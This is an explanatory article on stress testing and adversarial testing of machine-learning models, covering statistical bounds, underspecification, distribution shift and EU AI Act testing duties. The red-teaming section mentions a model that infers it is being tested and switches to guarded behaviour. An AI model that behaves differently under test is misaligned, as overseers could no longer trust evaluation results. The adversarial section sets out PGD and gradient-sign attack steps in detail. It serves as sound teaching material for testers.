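# Stress testing machine-learning systems before deployment: methods and limits

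## What testing before deployment can establish

A machine-learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Such systems score loan applications, flag suspicious X-rays, steer cars and hold conversations. Before a system is released, its developers or outside testers try to find out how it will behave, to avoid field failures, which are harmful or wrong outputs in real use. They can try only a small share of the inputs the system will later receive, so the conclusions that a good result supports depend heavily on how they chose the test inputs.

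### Training and the held-out test

A model that reads chest X-rays for signs of a collapsed lung is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an image and returns a score between 0 and 1, with a higher score meaning that a collapse is more likely. Developers train it on images that radiologists have already labelled. They measure how far the scores are from the labels and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. The parameters can end up fitting quirks of those particular images, so performing well on them is poor evidence that the model will perform well on new patients.

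The usual remedy is a held-out test. Developers set aside a random sample of the labelled images, train the model on the rest, and measure its performance on the sample. The held-out images come from the same source as the training images but had no influence on the parameters, so they can stand in for future images from that source. If the n held-out images are independent draws, the measured accuracy lies within about 1/√n of the true average accuracy in 95% of such tests. With 10,000 images, that is one percentage point. This holds even if nobody understands how the model works, but developers have to keep the held-out images out of their decisions. If they try fifty models and keep the one with the best held-out score, the images have in effect become training data.

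The guarantee covers average performance on future data from the same source, and a good average can hide consistent failure on a small group of cases. Suppose 2% of the images come from portable bedside machines, and the model gets all of those wrong but reads 97% of the others correctly. Its overall accuracy is still about 95%. A held-out score also doesn't determine how a model will behave under other conditions, because one training procedure can produce models that have equal held-out scores but behave differently under those conditions, a problem researchers call underspecification.

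Accuracy is also a misleading measure when the condition is rare. If 2 patients in 100 have a collapsed lung, a program that calls everyone healthy is 98% accurate. Many developers of medical and credit models therefore report the AUC ("area under the curve"). For collapsed lungs, this is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random X-ray from a patient with the condition than to one from a patient without it, counting ties as half. A perfect model gets 1, while random scoring gets 0.5, as does the program that calls everyone healthy. But the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Someone still has to choose the score at which the alarm goes off, and two hospitals using the same model with different cut-offs will have different numbers of missed patients and false alarms.

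### Distribution shift

Results on held-out data no longer guarantee how a system will perform once the source of its inputs changes. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, give the example of a hospital that upgrades to a new X-ray machine, which can alter the format or look of the images. They also describe feedback loops, in which a system's outputs change the data it receives later, as when film recommendations gradually change what viewers like.

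A shift in the data may do no harm, but it can be hard to tell whether it has. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, describe a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. If recorded listening falls, people may be listening less, in which case more of them really are about to leave. It is also possible that a faulty link between two databases has filled their activity records with zeros and their risk of leaving has not changed. The records can look the same in both cases.

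The researchers simulated both events and tested two standard ways of estimating the model's performance without waiting for new outcomes. They measured performance by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real leavers caught with the share of flagged customers who do leave. The first method gives more weight to old customers who resemble the new data. Its estimate was off by 0.01 on average when behaviour had changed, but by 0.16 after the database fault, worse than the 0.09 error from assuming that nothing had happened. The second method pairs each new record with an old customer and uses that customer's outcome. Its error was only 0.05 for the database fault but 0.41 for the change in behaviour. When both events occurred together, each method did worse than assuming no change. These are simulated events in one dataset, but the difficulty seems general. To know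 how a shift has affected a model, testers need correct answers for the new data or a sound idea of the cause. Correct answers often come late, and Leest and colleagues point out that a lender may learn of a default only months after granting the loan.

### One X-ray model under three methods

**Adversarial testing** is a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail, within stated limits on the attacker. These limits, called the threat model, cover what the attacker knows, what they may change and how much computation they can use. For the X-ray model, the attacker might be a fraudster who wants an insurer to pay for treating a collapsed lung that never happened. The tester might assume that this person has a full copy of the model, may alter the brightness of each pixel by at most 2 levels out of 255 (too little for a radiologist to notice), and can use an hour of computing time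 per image. Starting from a healthy X-ray, the tester calculates which small change to each pixel would raise the score, makes it, and repeats until the alarm goes off or the limits are reached. One success proves that an attacker within these limits can make the model fail, but an unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence that none can, since a better attacker might succeed. If the developers then add a defence, such as a filter that blurs every incoming image, the tester has to study the filter and design a new attack to get past it, called an adaptive attack.

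**Stress testing** uses inputs chosen to check a stated requirement that the held-out test does not cover. A domain-specific stress test takes its conditions from the hazards of one field of use, such as a new camera or an atypical emergency. Suppose the hospital will replace its X-ray machine and requires the model to miss no more than 5% of collapsed lungs on the new one. Testers borrow 400 X-rays of confirmed collapses from a hospital that already has the new machine. The model misses 48 of them, or 12%, compared with 4% on the old machine, so it fails the requirement. The result applies to this machine and these patients, and does not show how the model performs on children or with portable equipment.

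Engineers commonly express robustness as the gap between a model's accuracy on ordinary data and its accuracy on altered or shifted data. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may look more robust under one measure than under another. In the X-ray case, misses have tripled, but if 2% of patients have a collapsed lung, overall accuracy drops by only 0.16 percentage points.

**Sensitivity analysis** means measuring how much a system's output changes as its inputs or assumptions vary. The tester might darken one X-ray step by step, or rotate it a degree at a time, and record the score at each step. Or the tester might vary an assumption. Suppose the model catches 90% of collapses and wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients. If 10% of the patients have a collapsed lung, two alarms in three are correct. If 1% do, only about 15% of alarms are correct, though nothing about the model has changed. The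 question is what the output depends on, and how strongly. There is no pass or fail in this by itself. The score ought to move a great deal when the pocket of air around the lung grows, and hardly at all when someone changes the lettering in the corner of the image, and a person has to decide which dependence is acceptable. (Once that person writes down a limit, the same set of darkened images can serve as a stress test. The methods overlap at the edges.)

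### Finding failures and counting them

Testers may use a failure search to find at least one failure, however unusual, or a failure-rate estimate to say how often failures will occur in use. It is a mistake to read the result of a search as a failure rate.

Suppose testers suspect that a model struggles with X-rays in which the patient lay badly rotated. They select 40 such images, and the model misreads 12, a failure rate of about 30%. How much this adds to the overall failure rate depends on how common such images are. If 1 image in 100 is rotated, it adds 0.3 percentage points; if 1 in 10,000, it adds 0.003. Because the testers chose these images for their suspected difficulty, only field records can show how often they occur in practice. Adversarial inputs may have no stable frequency, since it depends on whether anyone attacks the system.

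Random sampling can easily miss rare errors. If one X-ray in 100,000 triggers an error, a random sample of 10,000 images has less than a 10% chance of exposing it. A tester who suspects such an error is more likely to find it by searching for images that trigger it.

### The rule of three

The main result in many test reports is that no failures were found. There is a simple way to work out how much evidence this provides about the failure rate.

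Let p be the unknown probability that the system fails on a single use. The chance that it gets through one test is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets through n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

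p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% bound is 0.1%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected failures in deployment by multiplying the number of uses by the failure rate. At a million uses a day, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 expected failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, because the tests don't rule out any rate below the bound.

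For small samples, the exact equation gives a slightly lower bound than the shortcut, but the bound is still high. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which sets out a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports no false signals among 20 components in a control arm where there was nothing to detect. The upper limit on the rate of false signals is still 13.9% by the exact equation, compared with 15% by the shortcut. That was within the 20% tolerance the study had set beforehand, but the paper offers no guarantee for new classes of component or changed conditions.

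Drug safety researchers have relied on this arithmetic for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its use under regulators' guidance when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. The rule also applies to subgroups, where problems often appear, using each subgroup's own n. If 60 of the 3,000 clean X-rays were of children, the bound for children is 5%.

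### The two assumptions behind the bound

The test inputs must be representative, meaning that they come from the same mix of inputs the system will meet in use. If a model makes no errors on 3,000 X-rays from an old machine, that result puts no bound on its failure rate with a new one. Carefully chosen hard cases are not representative either, even if the model passes them all. The same condition applies when testers estimate the number of future failures by multiplying a measured failure rate by the number of uses. If they measured the rate with prompts written to provoke a chatbot, the estimate holds only for users who send that mix of prompts.

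The tests must also be independent. Suppose the 3,000 X-rays come from 300 patients, ten each, and that whatever makes the model fail on one image of a patient makes it fail on the rest. The effective n is then 300, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines this problem in zero or near-zero results that AI developers have published. One OpenAI figure came from repeated runs of a single task. An Anthropic figure counted tasks, each with up to 30 attempts. A report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded, with the number of attempts depending on the challenge's difficulty. None of these counts can be used directly as n in the formula. A "0%" reported without counts is even less informative, because it could mean 0 out of 10 or, after rounding, 4 out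 of 1,000. The paper examined only one early document per developer, so it does not show how common such reporting is.

Before either assumption matters, testers must define failure and be able to detect it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask how thoroughly a trial's investigators looked for side effects, how many patients they followed, and for how long, before accepting that there were none. For chatbots, the number of failures depends on the definition. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* includes a small sensitivity analysis of this effect, with a strict definition that counts only harmful answers, a medium one that adds failures to refuse, and a broad one that also adds gibberish.

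### Failures too rare to test for

By this rule, a tester needs about 3 million representative, independent tests without a failure to support a claim of less than one failure per million uses. The same arithmetic gives the number of miles a driverless car must cover before a clean record is meaningful evidence of safety.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states this difficulty as a theorem about red-teaming, the practice of attacking an AI system to expose harmful behaviour. For any fixed way of scoring harm, there is a minimum harm rate below which a result of zero harm cannot be informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. This minimum depends partly on how many trials the tester can run. With 10,000 trials, for example, a system that fails once in a million uses will show no failures about 99% of the time, and one that fails once in ten million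 will show none about 99.9% of the time, so a clean result hardly distinguishes them. The paper concludes that for such rare harms the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and require other kinds of evidence. This conclusion depends on some categories of harm being this rare, which current evidence neither rules out nor establishes. Testing is even less informative if a model can infer that it is being tested and switches to a single guarded way of behaving, because combining many different tests then adds little.

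Long test campaigns usually turn up some failures, and the tester wants to know how likely the next input is to reveal a new one. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes updating an upper bound on that probability as results come in and stopping once it falls below a threshold chosen in advance. The bound has to come from the results because, without assumptions about the inputs, any bound fixed beforehand would have to be 100%. The unseen failures might be spread over an enormous number of very rare types. This method is more flexible than the rule of three, but in its basic form it needs the same two assumptions.

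### Legal duties to test

Article 15 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act covers high-risk systems, including AI in medical devices, hiring, education and law enforcement. Nolte and colleagues quote it as requiring "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance throughout a system's lifecycle. They take robustness to concern accidental causes such as errors and distribution shift, which stress tests examine, and cybersecurity to concern deliberate attacks, which adversarial testing examines. The Act permits an acceptable residual risk and leaves the technical detail to standards, so Article 15 doesn't set a required number of tests or a maximum failure rate.

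The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Article 55 requires providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate them and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Nolte and colleagues found no explicit equivalent of the robustness requirement. Providers must therefore test their models by attacking them, but these provisions don't expressly require the models to withstand noisy or shifted data.

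According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review lists medical devices in the later group, so the maker of an X-ray model sold as a medical device has until 2 August 2028 to comply.

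### What practitioners say testing cannot replace

Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *It Comes in Notebooks*, interviewed 13 people in Europe between December 2024 and March 2025 who had put machine-learning models into production. Before release, two of them tested their models on data with week-by-week shifts, to imitate the drift they expected in use. One of the two began with a small region and worked up to a country and then a continent. A third ran what was in effect a domain-specific stress test on a model for insurance claims, filtering the data by policy level, amount and disease to find cases the model could not handle reliably.

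The researchers report that practitioners consistently held that no test before release can replace checking a model in production. Invented data lack the scale and variety of real data. One interviewee relied on A/B tests, which split live users between two versions of a system and compare the results, and on interleaving experiments, which mix the outputs of both versions for the same user. The study interviewed only thirteen people, recruited through professional networks and social media, which is weak evidence for a claim about the whole industry, and its account of live experiments rests on that one interviewee. Live tests are good at detecting differences in average performance, but rare failures are as hard to count in them as in any other test, and real users suffer the consequences.

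Some of the failures these practitioners worried about were outside the model. One recalled a change to a database query that passed on bad data without stopping anything. The error could have cost close to millions of euros, and the practitioner's team added automatic alerts afterwards.

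## Google's identically trained models and their different stress-test results

Training a machine-learning model starts from random parameter values and uses the training examples in random order. Both depend on a number called the random seed. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, most of them at Google, trained sets of models that in most cases differed only in this number. Models with nearly equal scores on held-out data got noticeably different scores on stress tests. The paper's examples come from photographs, medical images, hospital records, text and genetics.

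In the journal version, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) define a pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a model. A pipeline is underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong held-out scores, so that the seed or some other arbitrary choice determines which one developers get.

### When the training data teach the wrong rule

A familiar explanation for why models do well on held-out data but badly in use is that the training data contain a misleading clue. D'Amour and colleagues cite a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous, so ink predicted cancer in the training images and in held-out images from the same source. A model that ignored the ink would have scored worse on those images. But a model meant to help doctors judge lesions will see the skin before anyone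 has marked it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure.

Retraining can help to tell the two problems apart. If the wrong rule comes from the data, every retrained model should learn it and fail in much the same way. If the pipeline is underspecified, some retrained models will fail and others won't, even though they were all trained on the same data. The remedies also differ. To remove the ink rule, developers have to change the data or accept a lower held-out score. An underspecified pipeline may already be able to produce a better model with the same held-out score, but developers need a further requirement to select it.

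### One epidemic, two forecasts

The paper's simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. It divides a population of N people into S who can still catch the disease, I who are infected and R who have recovered. Two parameters control it. An infected person passes the disease to β others a day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average:

dS/dt = −β(I/N)S

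dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

D'Amour and colleagues generated case counts from these equations, so the model matched the process that produced the counts. The program only had to recover β and D from the early counts. Early on, S is almost equal to N, so the second equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections therefore grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and the early counts contain almost no other information about β and D.

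With β = 0.5 and D = 5, or with β = 0.4 and D = 10, infections grow at a rate of 0.3 a day and double about every 2.3 days. When 5% of the population has caught the disease, the two rates are still close, at 0.275 and 0.280. Holding out a random tenth of the early days as a test set would not distinguish the two pairs, because both fit those days too.

The forecasts separate later. To find the peak, write s and i for the susceptible and infected shares of the population and divide the second equation by the first, which removes time:

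di/ds = −1 + 1/(βD·s)

Starting from s ≈ 1 and i ≈ 0, this integrates to i = 1 − s + ln(s)/(βD). Infections stop rising when βs = 1/D, that is, when s = 1/(βD). Substituting this value gives

peak share infected = 1 − (1 + ln(βD))/(βD)

The first pair has a βD of 2.5, and about 23% of the population is infected at the peak. The second has a βD of 4 and a peak of about 40%. A third pair, β = 1.3 and D = 1, has the same early growth but a peak of 3%. In the paper's own simulation, two parameter sets with identical fits to the observed counts predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

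The program's forecast depended on its starting guess for D. More early counts would have done little to show which forecast was right. Epidemiologists address this problem by using outside knowledge, such as clinical data on how long patients stay infectious and surveys of how many people they meet.

### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues sort stress tests by how testers build them. A **stratified test** divides ordinary test data into groups and scores the model on each. The researchers tested a model that recognises skin conditions in photographs this way, comparing its accuracy across skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which grades skin by its tone and response to sunlight. Such a test needs enough cases in every group but no new images.

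In a **shifted test**, the whole test set differs from the training data in a specific way. For example, ImageNet-C takes the validation photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and adds artificial damage such as pixelation, blur or simulated snow at several strengths. ObjectNet consists of photographs that crowdworkers took of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. A test set of images from a camera that wasn't used for the training data is also a shifted test.

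A **contrastive test** changes an individual input and compares the model's outputs before and after the change. In the paper, the researchers ran this kind of test on a model that rated how similar two sentences are. They compared its rating for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its rating for "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking". A model that has learned no link between doctors and gender should give both pairs the same rating. Average accuracy on a shifted test set could hide such a link, because it does not show which examples changed or in which direction.

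### Fifty models from one pipeline

The researchers trained the same pipeline several times, changing only the random seed, and confirmed that the models' held-out scores were nearly equal. They then gave every model the same stress test and looked at how much the results varied. They asked whether the variation was large, whether the held-out scores predicted it, and whether it reflected consistent differences between the models or only chance.

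Google researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and 30 copies of the larger BiT, which starts from a model already trained on 300 million images. The BiT copies shared that starting point and differed only in fine-tuning, the final stage of training. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, followed in brackets by the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

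| Test photographs | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 50 ResNets would lead the worst by about half a point on ordinary photographs and by about 11 points on pixelated ones. The size of the test set can't explain the 11-point gap, because with 50,000 images, the random choice of images would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.2 points. On the ImageNet-C tests, the researchers found no clear correlation between a copy's accuracy on ordinary images and its accuracy on damaged ones, so picking the copy with the best held-out score would not have found the one that handled damaged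 images best.

The size of the spread depends on the condition, though, and changing the brightness produced hardly any. The researchers used the most severe level of damage, at which the ResNets misclassified four in five pixelated photographs, and nobody would rely on any of the 50 in those conditions. The BiT results are more worrying in practice, because those models still classified about half of the damaged images correctly and the spread remained.

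### Eyes, skin, kidneys and genes

In the retinal experiment, which comes closer to a real decision, the researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs, varying only the random starting values at fine-tuning. They then tested the models on a camera type absent from the training data. The AUC varied more between models on the new camera than on the standard test set. Some extra variation is expected because there were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test that allowed for this still found a difference (p = 0.007).

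For two of the ten models, a given score corresponded to nearly the same chance of disease on the four familiar camera types. On the new camera, the relation differed markedly between the two, so a cut-off that suited one model could have been wrong for a clinic using the other. The paper reports no patient outcomes, so it does not show whether the differences would have mattered in screening. That evidence has to come from places such as the Thai clinics described in a later section.

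The skin-type evidence is weaker. Across ten models, accuracy within some skin types varied more than overall accuracy did, but when the researchers tested four types, only type IV's variation seemed unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03). With four comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result that low about 11% of the time. The researchers called the finding exploratory, but *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), a blog post about the work, omits that caution.

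The researchers trained 15 models to predict kidney injury from US veterans' hospital records, using five random seeds for each of three designs. They then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. These changes should barely affect a model that has learned only physiology. Two models that differed only in their seed both changed their predictions, one far more than the other, and their flipped decisions mostly concerned different patients or different moments. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day did just as well on held-out data, which fits the idea that developers can remove this kind of unwanted dependence without reducing that performance.

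In the genetic example, the models differed in the genetic variants they used rather than in their random seed. Many variants occur together so regularly that a model can use any one of a cluster in place of the rest. The researchers built 1,000 models to predict eye pressure from UK Biobank data, each using a different selection of variants from these clusters. The models did about equally well on British participants. Their performance varied far more on participants whom the study classed as non-British, and the correlation between a model's rank in one group and its rank in the other was only 0.135. A standard method of choosing the variants did slightly better in the British group but had no advantage in the other.

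### A result about one trained model

D'Amour and colleagues conclude from their work on BERT, an early language model, that stress-test results are "statements about individual model checkpoints", or saved copies of a trained model. They trained BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times. On the sentence-similarity task, agreement with human ratings stayed between 0.87 and 0.90, but the correlation between the models' gender associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Both the original training run and the fine-tuning affected the results.

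The conclusion seems right, and it also applies to model updates. Suppose a hospital tests a retinal model on its new camera and the model passes. Six months later, the developer retrains it on the same data plus a few thousand new images, and the held-out score rises slightly. The earlier pass is no longer good evidence about the model the hospital now has. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that the industry calls changes in predictions between versions "churn", and that churn can needlessly disrupt systems built around the old model even when accuracy has not improved.

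To make a claim about the pipeline, a developer has to test several models from it. The arithmetic behind the rule of three applies here, with each retraining as one trial. If ten retrained models all pass, the 95% upper bound on the share of retrainings that would fail is still 26%. If 50 pass, it is about 6%. These bounds cover only changes of seed. D'Amour and colleagues think their method understates the problem because it also varies only the seed, while real developers change learning rates, software and hardware too.

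Developers could instead train many models and keep the one that does best on the stress test. As with held-out data, they would then need fresh data to confirm the choice. The researchers found mostly weak correlations between stress tests, so a good result on one is little evidence of a good result on another.

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) examined ordinary test scores by training 60,000 networks with identical settings on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and splitting the test set in two. The quarter of networks that scored highest on the first half did only 0.02 points better than average on the second. Differences in held-out score between seeds were thus nearly all due to the particular test images, so a developer gains almost nothing by retraining until the score goes up. Jordan found real differences between seeds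 only when training was unstable or the test data came from a different distribution than the training data. This supports D'Amour and colleagues' finding that identically trained models can perform equally well on data like their training data but differ on other data.

### Newer and larger models

The 2020 experiments used models that are now old, and some of the sets of models were small, with five BERT models in one and ten retinal models in another. Later work uses larger sets, but much of it measures disagreement between models on ordinary test data rather than on stress tests.

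Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 medical-imaging models in groups of 50 that differed only in the starting values of the last layer. In their main experiments, all but two models were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best in their group. Yet the share of cases on which the 50 models did not all give the same prediction ranged from 1.2% for one group of blood-cell models to 50% for one group of breast-ultrasound models. For those cases, the diagnosis could depend on the starting values, though a single differing prediction among the 50 was enough for a case to be counted.

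Larger models agreed with each other more often when they were also more accurate. Increasing model size from 5.3 million to 19.5 million parameters raised breast-ultrasound accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1% and the share of cases with full agreement by 12.8 percentage points. For X-rays, neither figure changed much, though 5.2% of cases switched between stable and unstable. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest running several models and sending the cases they disagree on to a doctor. That would catch errors that depend on the seed, but not those that every model makes.

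Language models show a similar pattern. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Apart from two outlying runs, accuracy on multiple-choice questions was consistent across random seeds, but the models agreed only moderately on individual answers, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that, in models of up to a billion parameters, the particular training run affects which safety-test prompts a model fails more than the training data does.

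Fine-tuning also adds variation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that, in the most extreme case, the same fine-tuning of a small Llama model produced a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Every run was more harmful than the original model, but the size of the increase varied. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the spread between repeated fine-tunings was about twice the 3.4-point margin of error usually quoted for a benchmark of 1,000 questions. A developer who compared two single runs using only that margin could easily mistake random variation for an improvement.

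It is unclear whether the problem shrinks in the largest models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the next-word predictions of larger models trained with different seeds became more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. This is a reason to expect some improvement with size, but models that make similar predictions on average text may still behave differently on a stress test. Direct evidence is scarce because training large models repeatedly is expensive. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that researchers rarely compare seeds even for fine-tuning. In the earlier collections that van der Wal and colleagues list, the largest models are a group of ten with 7 billion parameters each.

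### Estimating accuracy without labels

A clinic with a new camera soon has thousands of images from it but few confirmed diagnoses, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate a model's accuracy from the images alone.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) builds on the most common approach, which estimates a model's accuracy from its confidence. A classifier gives each possible label a probability, and the highest of these is its confidence. If confidence were accurate, a model with an average confidence of 80% would be right 80% of the time. Neural networks are usually overconfident, so testers first correct the confidence using labelled data from the old source. One method divides the model's raw outputs by a number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A higher T makes the probabilities less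 extreme. If a model is 95% confident on average but only 88% accurate, testers raise T until the average confidence is 88%, then apply the same T to the unlabelled images from the new camera. If the average confidence on those images is 79%, that is the estimated accuracy. Another method finds the confidence level that 88% of the old images exceed, and takes the share of new images that exceed it as the estimated accuracy.

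Li and colleagues correct the model's confidence separately for each label, because models tend to be overconfident about common conditions and underconfident about rare ones, and then average several estimates. Across three classification tasks, their accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best earlier method. All but seven of the 197 shifts in these tasks were artificial. Errors were much larger for other measures, averaging 8 points for the AUC, 16 for the share of true cases caught, and 24 for the share of alarms that are correct, which are the figures a clinic would most want to know.

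All of this assumes that the correction learned on the old data still holds on the new data. Leest and colleagues observe that performance estimators commonly assume that the inputs have changed but their relation to the correct answers has not. Underspecification makes this assumption riskier. The two retinal models needed almost the same correction on the four old cameras but different corrections on the new one, so a correction carried over from the old cameras would have been wrong for at least one model.

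Testers can also estimate a model's error rate without labels by measuring how often retrained copies disagree. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that two independently trained models disagree about as often as either is wrong, provided that the models' averaged confidence is accurate. But the figures in D'Amour and colleagues' paper show that disagreement can fall well below the error rate. Pairs of ResNet-50 models disagreed on 16% of ordinary photographs, where their error rate was 24%, and on 51% of ObjectNet photographs, where it was 74%.

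To avoid this dependence on the model's own outputs, *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) uses a large outside model as a second opinion. It reports consistent improvements over earlier methods, though an outside model can also be wrong about an unfamiliar camera. Li and colleagues accept that no method can guarantee an estimate under arbitrary shift, and they recommend labelling a small sample when the shift is severe. A hundred randomly chosen images from the new camera, with confirmed diagnoses, would be enough to estimate the model's accuracy there to within about ten percentage points, and 400 would narrow that to about five.

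## Published defences retested by attackers who adapt

In adversarial testing, the tester acts as an attacker who studies the model and then chooses an input to cause an error, whereas errors from pixelated photographs or new cameras are unintended. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, where the attacker's goal and limits can be defined precisely in mathematical terms. Many of the defences they proposed stopped only the attacks they had tried, and in 2025 a large retest found the same problem in defences for language models.

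### The attacker's objective

Training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to reduce its error, which a loss function L measures. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the input to make the loss large. For an image x with correct label y, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed changes δ

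The threat model defines which changes an attacker may make to an image. A common one lets the attacker change each pixel value by at most a small amount, ε. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, ε is usually 8 brightness levels out of 255. A person would still recognise the object after such a change, so a wrong label is the model's mistake.

In a white-box test, the attacker has the model's parameters and knows how any defence works. In a black-box test, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, which may be the model's scores or only its final answer.

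### Projected gradient descent

Nobody can try every allowed change to an image, so white-box attackers usually follow the gradient. For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The standard search, projected gradient descent (PGD), works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the limits, by adding a random change of at most ε to each pixel.
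2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel by a fixed step α, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops rising, then start again from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

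Steps 2 to 4 amount to one formula:

x(t+1) = Proj[x(t) + α · sign(∇L(θ, x(t), y))]

With a limit of 8 levels and a step of 2, a pixel whose original value was 120 might start at 123 and then move to 125, 127 and 128, where the limit stops it. (The search climbs the loss. Researchers call it descent because that is the same as descending the loss with its sign reversed.)

A search like this can stop at a local maximum of the loss and miss a higher one. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The searches ended at many different altered images, but the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would rarely do much better, but acknowledged that isolated inputs with much higher loss could still exist.

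### Why random noise misses what a search finds

A simple linear model shows how small changes add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight of 0.01 and adds the results to get a score, and an attacker may change each input by at most 0.01. The most damaging choice is to raise every input by the full amount. Each one then adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, and together they add

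10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.0

If some weights were negative, the attacker would lower those inputs instead and get the same total.

Now suppose a tester changes every input by the same amount, but picks up or down at random. Most of the changes cancel. The average effect is zero, and the standard deviation is

√10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01

The search therefore moves the score about 100 times as far as typical noise does, using changes of the same size. If the score has to move by 0.5 to change the decision, the attacker needs only half the permitted change, while the effect of the noise would have to be 50 standard deviations from its average. A tester could run 10,000 noisy inputs without a failure and, by the rule of three, correctly report a failure rate below 0.03% under random noise, but that rate would not hold against an attacker who had seen the weights. The gap also widens with the size of the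 input, because the worst case grows in proportion to the number of values in the input, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this argument to explain why neural networks are so easy to fool. Their attack takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient, which is the best possible attack on a linear model. It made one network misread 89.4% of a set of handwritten digits. Training the network on digits with random noise hardly helped, and the error rates were still 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Training on attacked digits reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

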